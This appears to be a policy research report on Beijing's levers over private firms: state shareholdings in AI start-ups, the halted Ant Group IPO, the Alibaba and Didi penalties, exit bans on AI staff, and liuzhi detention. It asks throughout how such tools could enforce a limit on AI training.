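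The licence probably gives officials more leverage than the share does, because losing the licence would close the service. The share mainly adds information. A director who sees investment plans could learn of a large new data centre before it is built, though Wu would have had to attend the meetings to do so. Such early notice would help a government enforce a limit on training.

### State money in the AI start-ups

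State bodies also own shares in the younger AI companies, mostly as ordinary investors. The following figures come from WireScreen, which took Zhipu's from its listing prospectus and calculated the others from Chinese company filings in August 2026.

| Company | State holding |
|---|---|
| Zhipu | 4.9% with government bodies, and a further 3.5% with Tsinghua University |
| Moonshot | 18.1%, spread over eighteen government bodies |
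| DeepSeek | 0.28%, with a national AI fund |
| StepFun | Shanghai state investors joined in January 2026; percentages not yet available |
| MiniMax | No figure given |

None of the eighteen bodies behind the state's 18.1 per cent of Moonshot is on the company's share register. They put money into funds, which bought shares in Moonshot or in other funds that did. The largest of the eighteen is the national pension fund, with 7.4 per cent. Suppose a fund owns 10 per cent of a start-up and a city's finance bureau supplied a fifth of the fund's money. WireScreen would credit the bureau with 2 per cent of the start-up, but the fund's manager would normally cast the votes. Most of the state's stake in Moonshot is therefore probably a claim on profits, with little direct power over what the company builds.

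DeepSeek's state shareholder, the national AI fund, holds only 0.28 per cent of the company, but on the reported terms of the June 2026 funding round it is the only outside investor with voting rights. The commercial investors, including Tencent, accepted units without votes and agreed not to sell for five years. The fund cannot outvote Liang Wenfeng on anything, but its holding resembles a special management share because it is tiny and carries a privilege that no commercial investor has.

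None of these holdings is known to give the state a board seat or a veto, and WireScreen mentions no special management share at any of the five companies. But WireScreen traces who owns the shares, so it could miss special rights, which would be in charters and shareholder agreements. A new stake can also take a year or more to appear in public records, as Reuters found with the earlier deals.

Beijing could attach terms on AI to future stakes. Existing stakes have spread from news to video and then to companies with sensitive data. A company's charter could require the state director's approval for any training run above a set amount of computing. The stake would have to be in the company that owns or rents the chips, which is easier to arrange now that some AI developers are giving up their offshore structures. But each developer would need its own agreement, and ByteDance's stake was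 registered about a year and a half after it was agreed.

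## How did Beijing stop Ant Group's share sale and discipline Alibaba?

Regulators have openly stopped private companies' plans, though no public record shows a party organisation or a state shareholder doing so. In November 2020 regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. Five months later they fined Ant's affiliate Alibaba a record amount. In both cases officials acted against one named company over something they already knew about.

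### Ten days in the autumn of 2020

Ant began as Alipay, the payment service that the online-shopping group Alibaba set up in 2004. By 2020 Alipay had more than a billion users, and Ant was also selling them loans, insurance and investment funds. Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, controlled Ant. The law professor Angela Zhang points out in *Agility Over Stability* (2022) that almost 90 per cent of Ant's revenue came from financial services, although Ant called itself a technology company. That label kept Ant outside much of the regulation that banks face. It also raised Ant's value, because investors paid about four times as much for a technology company's profits as for a bank's.

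Ant planned to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. Fortune (2020) put the offering at $35 billion, and Reuters' *Ant Group's US$37b listing suspended in Shanghai and HK* (2020) put it at $37 billion. Either would have beaten the $29.4 billion record that the oil company Saudi Aramco had set a year earlier. The securities regulator, the CSRC, had hurried the application through because such a large listing would help Shanghai's new technology market.

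On 24 October Ma spoke to bankers and regulators at a conference in Shanghai. *Jack Ma is the poster child of Chinese tech* (Elegant and Chandler, 2020) quotes his complaints about "outdated supervision" and the "pawnshop mentality" of Chinese banks. He also called the Basel Accords, the international agreements on bank regulation, an "old people's club" and said that systemic risk was not China's problem, according to TechCentral's *Jack Ma's blunt words just cost him $35-billion* (2020). But the central bank was worried about systemic risk and had been drafting stricter capital rules for companies like Ant since 2018. Zhang thinks the speech was a last attempt to lobby against them.

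A week later, on 31 October, the committee which coordinated China's financial regulators, led by Vice-Premier Liu He, decided that similar financial activities should face the same regulation whoever carried them out. A newspaper affiliated with the central bank ran a series of commentaries rebutting Ma's speech point by point.

On 2 November the central bank and the regulators of banking, securities and foreign exchange summoned Ma and Ant's two top executives. The same day regulators published draft rules that would require online lenders to fund at least 30 per cent of any loan made jointly with a bank. Banks had been funding about 98 per cent of Ant's lending. On a loan of 1,000 yuan, Ant's own share would have risen from about 20 yuan to at least 300.

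The Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing on 3 November. Its one-paragraph *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) cites the summons and the changing regulation of financial technology. It concludes that Ant "may no longer meet the conditions" for a listing, or the disclosure requirements, and invokes one article from each of two sets of listing rules. Ant then froze the Hong Kong half of the sale itself. On 5 November, Ant and its underwriters called off the Shanghai share issue and promised refunds. The exchange's *Q&A on the Suspension of IPO by Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2021) describes this as the issuer's own decision.

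A company that sells shares must describe its business accurately, and Ant's description was out of date once regulators had proposed new lending rules. That gave the Shanghai exchange grounds to suspend the sale, so no financial regulator had to forbid it. The exchange had no power over the Hong Kong listing, but it presumably didn't need any, because Ant could hardly have sold only half the offering while regulators were rewriting the rules for its main business.

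The share sale was easy to stop because it had a public date and needed official permission, which officials could withdraw. By contrast, a company can start training an AI model without announcing a date or getting a stock exchange's approval.

### What the regulators did with Ant afterwards

The four financial regulators called Ant back on 26 December and published their complaints. According to the People's Bank of China's *PBC Deputy Governor Pan Gongsheng Answers Press Questions on Regulatory Talks*, Ant had weak corporate governance, defied compliance requirements, exploited gaps between regulators, shut out rivals and harmed consumers. The regulators made five demands and told Ant to produce a timetable. Ant had just lost a $35 billion share sale, but it still seemed slow to respond, Zhang writes, so the regulators summoned it again in April 2021 with more specific instructions.

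Caixin's *PBOC Q&A* (2021) sets out the resulting plan. Ant had to separate Alipay from its consumer-loan products, limit the personal data it collected, and shrink its money-market fund, Yu'e Bao. It also had to apply to become a financial holding company, which would bring all its financial businesses under the financial regulators.

The central bank had the most power over Ant, because Ant needed a central bank licence to run Alipay. The banking and insurance regulator could set terms for Ant's lending, and the CSRC could do so for its fund business. None of them could enforce the competition law, which is the job of the market regulator, SAMR. The central bank still tried to extend its reach in January 2021, when it published draft rules that mentioned breaking up a dominant payment company. Zhang notes that the competition law did not provide for break-ups as a remedy for abuse of dominance,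 and that a central bank rule cannot override a national law.

In January 2023 Ant changed its voting arrangements, cutting Ma's share of the votes from about 50 per cent to 6 and leaving no single shareholder in control. In their published demands, regulators had called for better corporate governance but had not mentioned Ma's votes. That July financial regulators fined Ant 7.12 billion yuan ($985 million) over governance, consumer protection and money-laundering controls. At the end of 2024 Ant said it had no immediate plans to list. The halt had lasted four years by then, but it applied only to the share sale, and Ant's existing business had continued throughout.

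### Alibaba's fine, and Meituan's

On 24 December 2020 SAMR announced in a single sentence on its website that it was investigating Alibaba. Officials raided the company the same day, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Zhang told Hendrix (2024), in *How China Regulates Tech*, that Alibaba's shares fell by more than 13 per cent the next day, wiping over $100 billion off its market value. That loss was more than 35 times the eventual fine. SAMR had not made such surprise announcements before, and Zhang believes SAMR meant to hurt Alibaba's reputation.

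The investigation concerned a policy that merchants called "choose one of two". Since 2015 Alibaba had forbidden merchants to open shops or join promotions on rival platforms, as Yicai Global's *Alibaba Group Fined USD2.78 Billion for Abusing Dominant Market Position* reports. China's competition law bars a dominant company from restricting its partners in this way without good reason. SAMR could fine a violator between 1 and 10 per cent of its annual sales, according to TechNode (2021).

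SAMR fined Alibaba 4 per cent of its 2019 sales in China, which were 455.712 billion yuan, so the fine came to 18.228 billion yuan, or about $2.8 billion. This was three times the previous record, which the American chipmaker Qualcomm had paid in 2015, according to Caixin (2021). But Qualcomm's fine was 8 per cent of its sales, and Slaughter and May suggest that Alibaba got the lower rate because it cooperated. Alibaba said it accepted the penalty "with sincerity". Its executives did not expect the fine or the end of exclusivity to materially affect the e-commerce business, according to Wolters Kluwer's *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba*. Zhang says the shares rose by about 7 per cent.

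The decision ordered Alibaba to end the exclusivity policy and to send SAMR compliance reports for three years. SAMR also issued a guidance letter with sixteen requests on matters such as data protection and the treatment of merchants. The letter was not legally binding, but Alibaba had good reason to follow it because one sentence on SAMR's website had just cut the company's value by $100 billion.

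SAMR opened a similar case against the food-delivery company Meituan in late April 2021. On 8 October it fined Meituan 3.443 billion yuan (Rong, Sokol and colleagues, 2023, *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition*), less than a fifth of the fine it gave Alibaba, a larger company.

SAMR also used the Alibaba case to put pressure on companies it had not investigated. On 13 April 2021, three days after the fine, it and other agencies summoned 34 large internet companies, gave them a month to correct their practices and had them publicly promise to obey the law. This was closer to an industry-wide order than the fines were, but it concerned conduct that outsiders could see. When a platform forces a merchant off a rival's site, both the merchant and the rival can complain. JD.com, an online retailer, had complained about Alibaba as early as 2015. Regulators could not rely on such victims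 to report a secret AI training run, because it would have none.

SAMR could do more about proposed mergers than completed ones. In July 2021, it blocked Tencent's plan to merge the game-streaming platforms Huya and Douyu. For old deals that companies had failed to report, the law capped fines at 500,000 yuan, and as of early 2022 SAMR had not unwound any of them.

### Why the campaign began

The best-documented motive for stopping Ant's share sale is concern about financial risk. If Ant's borrowers had defaulted, its partner banks would have borne most of the losses, and the central bank would have had to rescue them. Officials had recently seen online lending go wrong at Ezubao, a site that claimed to match lenders with borrowers but turned out to be a fraud. It cost more than 900,000 people almost 50 billion yuan, and protests broke out in 34 cities. Pekingnology's *Detailed breakdown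 of PBoC deputy governor's Q&A on Ant Group* called the regulators' December demands "too technical to be persecution". But financial risk does not explain why the CSRC had been speeding up the listing, or why SAMR acted against Alibaba's contracts with merchants.

Monopoly is a better explanation for why regulators chose Alibaba than for why they acted in December 2020. Alibaba and Tencent had divided much of the Chinese internet between them, and users of Tencent's WeChat could not open a link to Alibaba's shopping site. On 11 December the Politburo made it a priority to strengthen antitrust enforcement and prevent the "disorderly" expansion of capital, and the Alibaba investigation followed within two weeks. No one has pointed to any new evidence of wrongdoing that SAMR had, and JD.com's complaint was five years old.

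Many Western reports treated the affair as punishment of Jack Ma, and his disappearance from public view soon afterwards encouraged that reading. The timing also supports it, since the summons came nine days after the speech. Zhang cites press reports that the speech infuriated senior leaders, that Xi personally stopped the offering, and that investigators had found politically connected families among Ant's investors. These reports may well be right, but outsiders can't check what leaders felt. The China Story's *The Dreary and the Dramatic* warns that tales of elite intrigue in Beijing often have a conspiratorial tone. The central bank had also begun drafting rules two years before the speech, which fits poorly with a purely personal motive.

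The fourth explanation is that regulation was overdue. As late as May 2020, the government's annual work report promised "cautious and tolerant" treatment of internet platforms. Competition officials had let Alibaba and Tencent make hundreds of acquisitions without review, because the companies used variable interest entities and no agency wanted to legitimise those structures by ruling on them. Complaints had also been building up about dangerous deadlines for delivery riders and high commissions for restaurants. This explanation accounts for the breadth of the campaign, since each agency had a backlog of problems.

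The explanations are compatible. Zhang believes that real regulatory concern mattered most, and that the speech brought the dispute to the top leadership, which then concluded that the whole sector was out of control. This account seems the most convincing because it explains both the old plans and the sudden action.

### Do the agencies wait for a signal?

In *High Wire* (2024), Zhang turns this account into a general model of Chinese regulation, whose three features she calls hierarchy, volatility and fragility. Agencies answer to the leadership above them, so while the leadership favours an industry they do little, even if they can see trouble. Bad news reaches the leadership slowly and loses detail on the way. When a crisis finally gets the leadership's attention and it signals a change, every agency tries to prove its loyalty, and together they do too much. News of the damage is again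 slow to reach the top, and then policy swings back. Zhang says the crackdown lasted about eighteen months, until the government signalled an easing in early 2022.

The Alibaba case fits the model closely. For five years, SAMR and its predecessors used only weak laws against exclusivity. After the Politburo had spoken, SAMR finished a full investigation in under four months, compared with fifteen months for the Qualcomm investigation.

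Ant fits less well, because the central bank pressed for tighter rules while the leadership still favoured the industry. Zhang argues that it did so because, unlike other regulators, it would have to pay for a collapse. Even so, it could not stop the CSRC from approving the sale until Liu He's committee had acted.

The penalties themselves show little sign of overreaction, since the fine was 4 per cent when the law allowed 10. The excess lay in how many agencies acted at once and in how investors responded. By Zhang's figures, Alibaba lost over 75 per cent of its market value during the crackdown, although that fall surely had other causes. The retreat did not undo everything. SAMR's competition bureau gained a higher rank in November 2021 and reportedly planned to grow from about 40 officials to 150.

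Zhang developed the model largely from these cases, so the fact that they fit it is only weak evidence for it. China's Covid policy, which Zhang says went from laxity to severe lockdowns to sudden relaxation, is a somewhat better test. In 2026, Zhang and the management scholar S. Alex Yang gave a milder account in Sinica's *The Platform State*, comparing the state to Apple running its app store, setting the rules and letting private firms compete. They argue that this arrangement reduces the state's information problem. The older model is still more useful for understanding how Beijing restrains industries, because the newer one describes how it builds them.

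If the older model is right, ministries would compete to enforce an AI restraint order once the leadership had clearly given one. Before that they would probably do little, and the leadership might hear about a dangerous AI model late. Zhang said in Project Syndicate's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI* that the lax approach to AI "could sow the seeds for a regulatory crisis tomorrow".

### What the campaign did to investment

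SAMR's guidelines for internet platforms, in force from 7 February 2021, restricted practices such as exclusive dealing, discriminatory pricing and aggressive acquisitions. If they worked as intended, smaller companies should have had more room to grow. *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, tested this by comparing 41 industries where six big platforms had a strong presence with 127 where they did not. The six were Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Didi, Meituan and JD.com.

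The data cover 19,196 companies and 16,984 investments over the twelve months before and after the guidelines. The difference-in-differences method compares the change in investment in the platforms' industries with the change elsewhere, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally. If investments had fallen from 100 to 70 a month in the platforms' industries and from 100 to 90 elsewhere, the estimated effect of the guidelines would be 20 of the 30 lost investments.

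Relative to the other industries, monthly investments in the platforms' industries fell by 22.66 per cent and the number of new firms by 17.37 per cent. Most of the fall in investment was in early-stage funding. The researchers found no sign that investors were moving their money abroad, and they think uncertainty about future rules made investors cautious. New start-ups in these industries tended to have business models less like those of the big platforms.

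The fall is probably real, but the guidelines may not have caused all of it. The 41 industries include education services and game development, which Beijing targeted with separate orders in the same year. The main dataset in the 2023 version also leaves out industries that the government had long supported, so it can't be used to measure how much money moved into them. Zhang believes that investors shifted towards these favoured technologies, and that the campaign entrenched the large companies it was meant to restrain.

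The large companies also cut back on investing. Tencent reduced its stake in JD.com from 17 per cent to 2.3 per cent in December 2021, and ByteDance closed its strategic investment department a month later. Rong and colleagues link both moves to the guidelines. If rules on a few business practices could cut investment in whole industries by about a fifth, an order that stopped AI companies from training their main product would probably cut it by much more.

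## Why was Didi punished after listing in New York?

Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, sold shares in New York on 30 June 2021, reportedly after the internet regulator, the CAC, had advised it to wait. Two days later the CAC opened a review that kept Didi from signing up new users for eighteen months and led to a fine of about 8 billion yuan. Regulators had stopped Ant Group's share sale before trading began, but they punished Didi severely only after the warning had failed to prevent its listing.

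### From the warnings to the fine

Didi had 493 million annual users when it filed confidentially with the American securities regulator in April 2021. In the weeks before the listing, CAC officials reportedly questioned the security of its network and the sensitivity of its maps, and advised it to delay until it had completed an internal security review. *How Didi's data debacle doomed China's love affair with Wall Street* (Chandler, McGregor and Barrett, 2021) attributes this account to the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times. Bloomberg's reporters dated the request to "months before" the listing, according to *Didi Pays $740 Million to Settle Lawsuit Over US IPO* (Claims Journal, 2025). Didi says it never received an explicit warning.

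The sale raised $4.4 billion at $14 a share, the largest overseas listing by a Chinese company since Alibaba's in 2014. On Friday 2 July the CAC announced a cybersecurity review and barred Didi from registering new users. On Sunday it told app stores to remove Didi's app, though people who already had the app could still use it. On Monday it extended the review to two more Chinese companies with American listings. Didi's shares fell 5 per cent on Friday and a further 25 per cent on Tuesday, when the market reopened after a holiday.

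In December 2021 Didi said it would leave the New York exchange and list in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong plan stalled in March 2022 after the CAC told executives that Didi still did not meet its security requirements, and the shares fell by 44 per cent. Didi left the New York exchange in June.

On 21 July 2022 the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion). It also fined Cheng Wei, the founder and chief executive, and Jean Liu, the president, 1 million yuan each. The company's fine was more than 4 per cent of its annual revenue, close to the legal maximum of 5 per cent, according to Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi's $1.2B Fines* (2022). Relative to the maximum, it was much harsher than Alibaba's. In January 2023 the CAC let Didi register new users again, and the app returned to app stores.

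### What a cybersecurity review is

In a cybersecurity review, officials assess whether a company's equipment or handling of data threatens national security. The rules in force when Didi listed dated from 2020 and mainly covered operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, that were buying network equipment and services. A grid operator that wanted foreign servers, for example, might have to show that the supplier could not use them to cut off the power.

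Creemers and Webster note in *Cybersecurity Review Measures (Revised)* (2022) that it was unclear what this had to do with a ride-hailing company's share sale. The CAC also cited the National Security Law and the Cybersecurity Law, but did not point to any rule requiring Didi to seek a review before listing.

The CAC published a draft rule on foreign listings on 10 July 2021, eight days after it opened its review of Didi, according to Creemers (2021), in *Cybersecurity Review Measures (Revised, Draft for Comment)*. Under the final version, in force since 15 February 2022, any online platform that holds the personal information of more than one million users must apply for a review before it submits listing papers to a foreign exchange. Didi had almost 500 million users, so under this rule it would have had to apply to the CAC before its confidential filing in April.

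Reviewers must consider whether a foreign government could use the listing to influence, control or misuse important data. They have 10 working days to decide whether a review is necessary. A preliminary review can take up to 45 more, and the other agencies involved then have 15 to reply. If the agencies all agree, the process takes at most 70 working days, or about fourteen weeks. If they disagree, a special procedure adds 90 working days or longer, and the Party's cyberspace commission has to approve the result. Time spent waiting for extra documents doesn't count toward these limits, so officials can hold up a listing for most of a year without refusing it.

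### What the CAC accused Didi of

The CAC described 16 violations involving 64.7 billion items of data, which Webster (2022) translates in *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe 'Despicable' Data Abuses*. These were the main ones:

| What Didi did, according to the CAC | Items of data |
|---|---|
| Analysed where passengers intended to go without clearly telling them | 53.976 billion |
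| Collected too much clipboard content and too many lists of installed apps | 8.323 billion |
| Analysed passengers' home cities and out-of-town trips without clearly telling them | 1.842 billion |
| Collected too many precise locations, some while the app ran in the background | 167 million |
| Collected too many home and work addresses | 153 million |
| Collected too much facial recognition data | 107 million |
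| Stored drivers' national identity numbers unencrypted | 57.8 million |
| Illegally collected screenshots from users' photo albums | 12 million |

The first row accounts for more than four-fifths of the total. Guessing where a passenger wants to go is an ordinary function of a ride-hailing app, and the CAC complained that Didi had not given clear notice of it. The screenshots and unencrypted identity numbers look much worse but add little to the total.

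The CAC said its security review had also found that Didi refused to carry out regulators' clear requirements, maliciously evaded supervision and was guilty of "feigning compliance". The Chinese phrase means obeying in public and defying in private. The CAC kept the details secret, citing national security. Nye and Sun (2026), in *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment*, connect the charge with Didi's decision to list. They may be right, but the charge could instead refer to the CAC's complaint that Didi had not fully corrected its data practices when told to.

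The CAC did not mention the listing in its decision. It said the violations began in June 2015, but it did not open its review until two days after Didi's shares started trading. The listing must have determined at least the timing of the review.

Officials also had some reason to worry about Didi's data. In 2015 the state news agency Xinhua used the company's ride records to show how busy government offices were. The Ministry of Public Security was among the busiest, and the anti-corruption office was fairly quiet. A foreign intelligence service would find such records useful. But American regulators ask a listed company for financial information, not passengers' journeys, and a Didi vice-president said the company kept all its Chinese users' data on servers in China. Thomas Gatley, an analyst at the research firm Gavekal, thought Chinese regulators did not know what weaknesses Didi had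 and wanted to find out before an American regulator could.

The CAC probably wanted Didi to delay its listing because it was concerned about data, and Didi's refusal to wait probably explains much of the severity of the punishment. Steve Tsang, a China scholar in London, thought Xi wanted no technology company to believe it was big enough to ignore the Party. The CAC said openly that it wanted each case to serve as a warning to others.

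### Why Didi went ahead

If Didi's account is true, nobody clearly told it to stop. The CAC had no legal power over overseas listings and had never blocked one. Angela Zhang told Chandler and colleagues that Didi may have underestimated the CAC's leverage because there were no public precedents. A suggestion to wait from such an agency was easy to treat as advice. But Didi's executives seem to have known that the listing was sensitive. They declined to ring the exchange's opening bell, and the company did not mention the listing on its Weibo account, though they may only have wanted to avoid attention in the middle of the crackdown, on the day before the Party's hundredth anniversary.

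American investors sued Didi, alleging that it had hidden and disobeyed an order to postpone its IPO. In March 2024, federal judge Lewis Kaplan let the case proceed, as Stempel reports in *Chinese ride-hailing company Didi Global must face US investor lawsuit over IPO* (2024). He found the allegations sufficient for a lawsuit but did not decide whether they were true.

Didi then found about 40,000 relevant documents and sent them to the Chinese authorities for approval. After the authorities replied, it withheld about 2,100 and redacted parts of 1,500 more. According to Kaplan's March 2025 order in *In re DiDi Global Inc. Securities Litigation*, Didi's list of the withheld documents described almost all of them only as "government information". Kaplan later made Didi answer a question about officials' specific inquiries into its data security, but not a broader one about its meetings with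 Chinese agencies, as Favro recounts in *Addressing Cross-Border Discovery*.

Didi settled for $740 million without admitting fault, and Kaplan approved the deal in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Didi's $740 Million IPO Investor Settlement Gets Court Approval* (2026). The case therefore ended without a trial on whether the CAC had given an order or a hint.

Another possible explanation is that regulators disagreed and Didi listened to the ones it preferred, though there is little public evidence of such a dispute. It is much clearer that no regulator had an obvious power to forbid the sale. Didi's parent was a Cayman company, which made it foreign under Chinese law, and the securities law's provision on overseas share sales covered only domestic companies (Conflict of Laws' *Red-chip enterprises' overseas listing* sets out the argument). The Shanghai exchange had been able to suspend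 Ant's sale, but Chinese regulators have no authority over the New York exchange. The securities regulator, the CSRC, was not among the twelve agencies behind the 2020 review rules but was added in the 2022 revision, which suggests that officials thought poor coordination had been part of the problem.

Didi was also under pressure from its investors. A person close to the company told the Wall Street Journal that Didi went ahead with the listing because its investors wanted a big payout (Euronews, 2021). SoftBank, Uber and Tencent had all held shares for years while Didi lost money, including $1.6 billion in 2020. Didi made a $95 million profit in the first quarter of 2021, so it was a good time to sell.

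The executives also had personal financial reasons to list quickly. Some of them had received $3 billion in stock options shortly before the listing, and Cheng owned 6.5 per cent of the company, a stake worth about $4.4 billion at the listing price. Cheng's personal fine of 1 million yuan, or about $148,000, was trivial by comparison, but the fall in the share price cost Cheng far more. By March 2024 Didi was worth about $19 billion, and a stake of the same size would have been worth $1.2 billion.

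Gatley believed that Didi went ahead because its executives feared that a delayed listing would never happen. Ant's share sale, halted eight months earlier, was still on hold. Kaplan also thought it plausible that Didi wanted to sell shares before "the window for high valuation Chinese IPOs in the United States" closed.

Didi may have expected Beijing to forgive it eventually. It had survived a scandal in 2018, when drivers on its car-pooling service murdered two passengers, and it still handled 88 per cent of China's ride-hailing trips in late 2020. Alibaba's shares had also risen after its fine in April 2021. No one has shown that Didi's executives reasoned this way. Still, the company fared better than the headlines suggested. The fine and the settlement together came to about $1.9 billion, less than half of what it had raised. By August 2025, Claims Journal reports, its business in China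 had grown to 37.1 million transactions a day, but it still had no date for a Hong Kong listing and its shares remained far below $14. Investors who bought at the listing bore much of the loss.

The most convincing explanation seems to be that Didi feared it would soon lose the chance to list, because this also explains why the warning failed. A company that receives an informal warning learns that a ban may be coming, which gives it a reason to act first. An AI developer that heard Beijing was considering a limit on training might start its largest run early, or publish a model's parameters while that was still legal.

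The eventual penalty could not have had much effect on Didi's decision to list either. The 5 per cent maximum came from the Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in November 2021, four months after the listing. The CAC said Didi's violations had continued after the law took effect, which allowed the regulator to use it.

### How later companies approached a listing

Companies with offshore holding structures must now ask the CSRC before they list abroad, and large platforms must also ask the CAC. These requirements remove most of the ambiguity that Didi could exploit, because a company can no longer claim that it heard only a suggestion. Its bankers and lawyers are also unlikely to proceed without the required documents.

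Hong Kong became a more attractive place for Chinese companies to list. According to TechNode's *Do China's new cybersecurity rules spell the end of overseas IPOs* (2022), a foreign listing requires a cybersecurity review, but a Hong Kong listing requires one only if it could affect national security. China Briefing's *A Close Reading of China's New Cybersecurity Review Measures* predicted that this difference would push companies to Hong Kong, and Zhipu and MiniMax later chose to list there. American policy also pushed companies toward Hong Kong. Under a December 2020 law, Chinese companies could be removed from American exchanges if they withheld their audit papers from regulators, and in August 2021 the American securities regulator paused new Chinese listings.

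Nye and Sun see a broader change, in which companies adopt Beijing's priorities before anyone tells them to. Their examples include Alibaba's promise in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure, and Zhipu's training of models on Huawei chips. Both companies also had commercial reasons, since Alibaba's customers were ordering more computing than it could supply and American sanctions had restricted Zhipu's access to foreign chips. We can't tell much from such cases about whether a company would give up something profitable because of a hint. At least one company, Manus, agreed to sell itself to Meta without waiting for permission.

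## What happens to founders and executives who fall out of favour?

Didi's founder, Cheng Wei, received a small fine and kept running the company. Other business people have lost their jobs, their right to travel or their liberty. Officials can summon executives for talks, press them to resign, stop them at the border, hold them in secret for more than a year, or put them on trial. Outsiders often don't know who gave the order or why. The famous technology founders have mostly been treated leniently, while two of the harshest sentences went to outspoken businessmen in property and farming.

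### Jack Ma's absence

A summons for "talks" carries no penalty of its own. Regulators tell executives what is wrong and what they expect, and the executives know that something worse may follow. Jack Ma attended such talks on 2 November 2020 and then dropped out of public view until 20 January 2021, when he spoke to rural teachers in a short video. Alibaba's shares in Hong Kong rose by more than 8 per cent that day.

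Many people assumed that the authorities had detained Ma, but no evidence of this has come out. Bloomberg reported that officials had advised him to stay in the country. If so, the advice had lapsed by October 2021, when Ma travelled to Spain. The Financial Times later found him living in Tokyo. He returned to mainland China in March 2023, and in February 2025 he sat in the front row at Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs. The reason for his absence is not known, and he may simply have decided to keep quiet after seeing the consequences of one speech.

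### The founders who stepped down in 2021

Three well-known founders gave up senior posts within eight months of each other, in the middle of the crackdown.

| Founder | Post | Stated reason | Other circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colin Huang, Pinduoduo (online shopping) | Chairman, March 2021 | Research in food and life sciences | Had stopped being chief executive in July 2020, before Ma's speech |
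| Zhang Yiming, ByteDance | Chief executive, announced May 2021 | Dislike of managing people; wish to think about the long term | A state body had bought its 1 per cent stake three weeks earlier |
| Su Hua, Kuaishou | Chief executive, October 2021 | Long-term strategy | Stayed on as chairman; the shares had lost most of their peak value |

No public evidence shows that an official told any of the three to leave. The crackdown is least likely to explain Huang's departure, because he had begun to withdraw before it started. Su's company was losing money, so his departure could have been an ordinary change of management. The timing of Zhang Yiming's looks more suspicious, but he could also have decided on his own that a high profile was unwise that year. All three kept large shareholdings, so they may have lost less influence than their change of title suggests.

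### Exit bans and the passports of AI researchers

An exit ban stops a person from leaving China but does not otherwise restrict them. In September 2023 the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred Charles Wang Zhonghe, a senior banker at the Japanese firm Nomura, from leaving the mainland. Wang could still travel within the country. The report linked the ban to an investigation of another banker, so Wang may have been wanted only as a witness.

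A law in force since 2013 already let ministries bar citizens from leaving China if they considered them a danger to national security. In July 2026 the State Council added a regulation that covers technology. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets MOFCOM and other ministries bar a citizen who breaks technology export rules in a way that "may endanger" industrial or technological security. Bans on other grounds in the same article last between six months and three years, but the technology ban has no stated limit. Officials must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision. They can withhold this notice if it might affect national security, so an engineer might learn of a ban only at the airport.

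The State Council's regulation on entering and leaving China took effect on 15 September. CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises exporters, says in *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026) that the regulation gives a clear legal basis for exit bans like the one reported on the chief executive of Manus. The CAC had told the public that ordinary travellers had nothing to fear, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

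The travel limits on AI staff are different because nobody has accused these people of an offence. In March 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that some DeepSeek employees had given up their passports. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reports that by May 2026 government agencies were requiring leading AI specialists at private firms, including Alibaba, to get approval before going abroad. In some cases the companies collect the passports themselves, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

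In September officials extended the limits to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who now need permission even for a short trip, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流* (黃, 2026). It isn't a blanket ban, and it is unclear whether every restricted person's family faces the same rule. Officials plan to add more people to the list. Nearly everything known about these limits comes from reporters' anonymous sources, but the reports agree with each other and with the new regulation.

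Beijing had long placed such limits on managers of state companies and scientists in sensitive fields. Now that it has extended them to private AI firms, it can identify many of the people who matter most to frontier AI and keep them within reach. The limits are meant to stop these people from taking technology to the United States, but a list of who they are would also help a government that wanted to halt their work.

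### Detention without a lawyer

Liuzhi, or "retention in custody", is detention outside the criminal justice system by the National Supervisory Commission and its local branches, which work jointly with the Party's discipline inspectors. In 2018 it replaced an older Party practice, *shuanggui*, under which detainees had often killed themselves. A CNN report carried by KVIA describes how builders design the new centres to prevent suicide.

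The commission mainly targets officials, but it can also detain private business people. *Supervision Law (Amendment)* (Zhu and Wei, 2024) sets out the old and new texts of the law side by side. Article 24 lets investigators detain anyone they suspect of paying a bribe or of joining in an official's crime. A founder suspected of giving a city official shares in return for cheap land could be detained, for example. Investigators must already have some evidence and a further ground, such as a risk of flight or simply that the case is "major or complex". The commission's own leaders make the decision without a judge, though a local commission needs approval from the one above it.

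Until June 2025, investigators could hold a suspect for up to six months. Now they can hold someone for three months, extend that by three more, and add another two if the likely sentence is at least ten years, for a total of eight. If they discover another serious crime, they can restart the count once. Caixin's *China Bolsters Graft Watchdog With New Powers* (2025) gives the maximum as 14 months.

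Suspects have no access to a lawyer during this time, as Dang (2024) reported when the amendment was still a draft. Investigators must notify the family and the employer within 24 hours, unless they think this would hinder the case. Radio Free Asia's *EXPLAINED* (2025) cites a human rights group's finding that detainees have no way to appeal. The law does let detainees and relatives ask for a milder measure or complain, but only to the supervisory bodies themselves.

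Detentions rose from 26,000 in 2023 to 38,000 in 2024, according to Radio Free Asia, and to 47,000 in 2025, according to *China's anti-graft authorities reveal extent of year's work* (Yang, 2026). For comparison, prosecutors approved the arrest of 664,000 criminal suspects in 2025, according to the Supreme People's Procuratorate's *最高人民检察院工作报告* (2026). National figures for years before 2023 are missing, and the campaign group Safeguard Defenders (2024) could only estimate a total of between 92,300 and 184,600 cases from March 2018 to September 2024.

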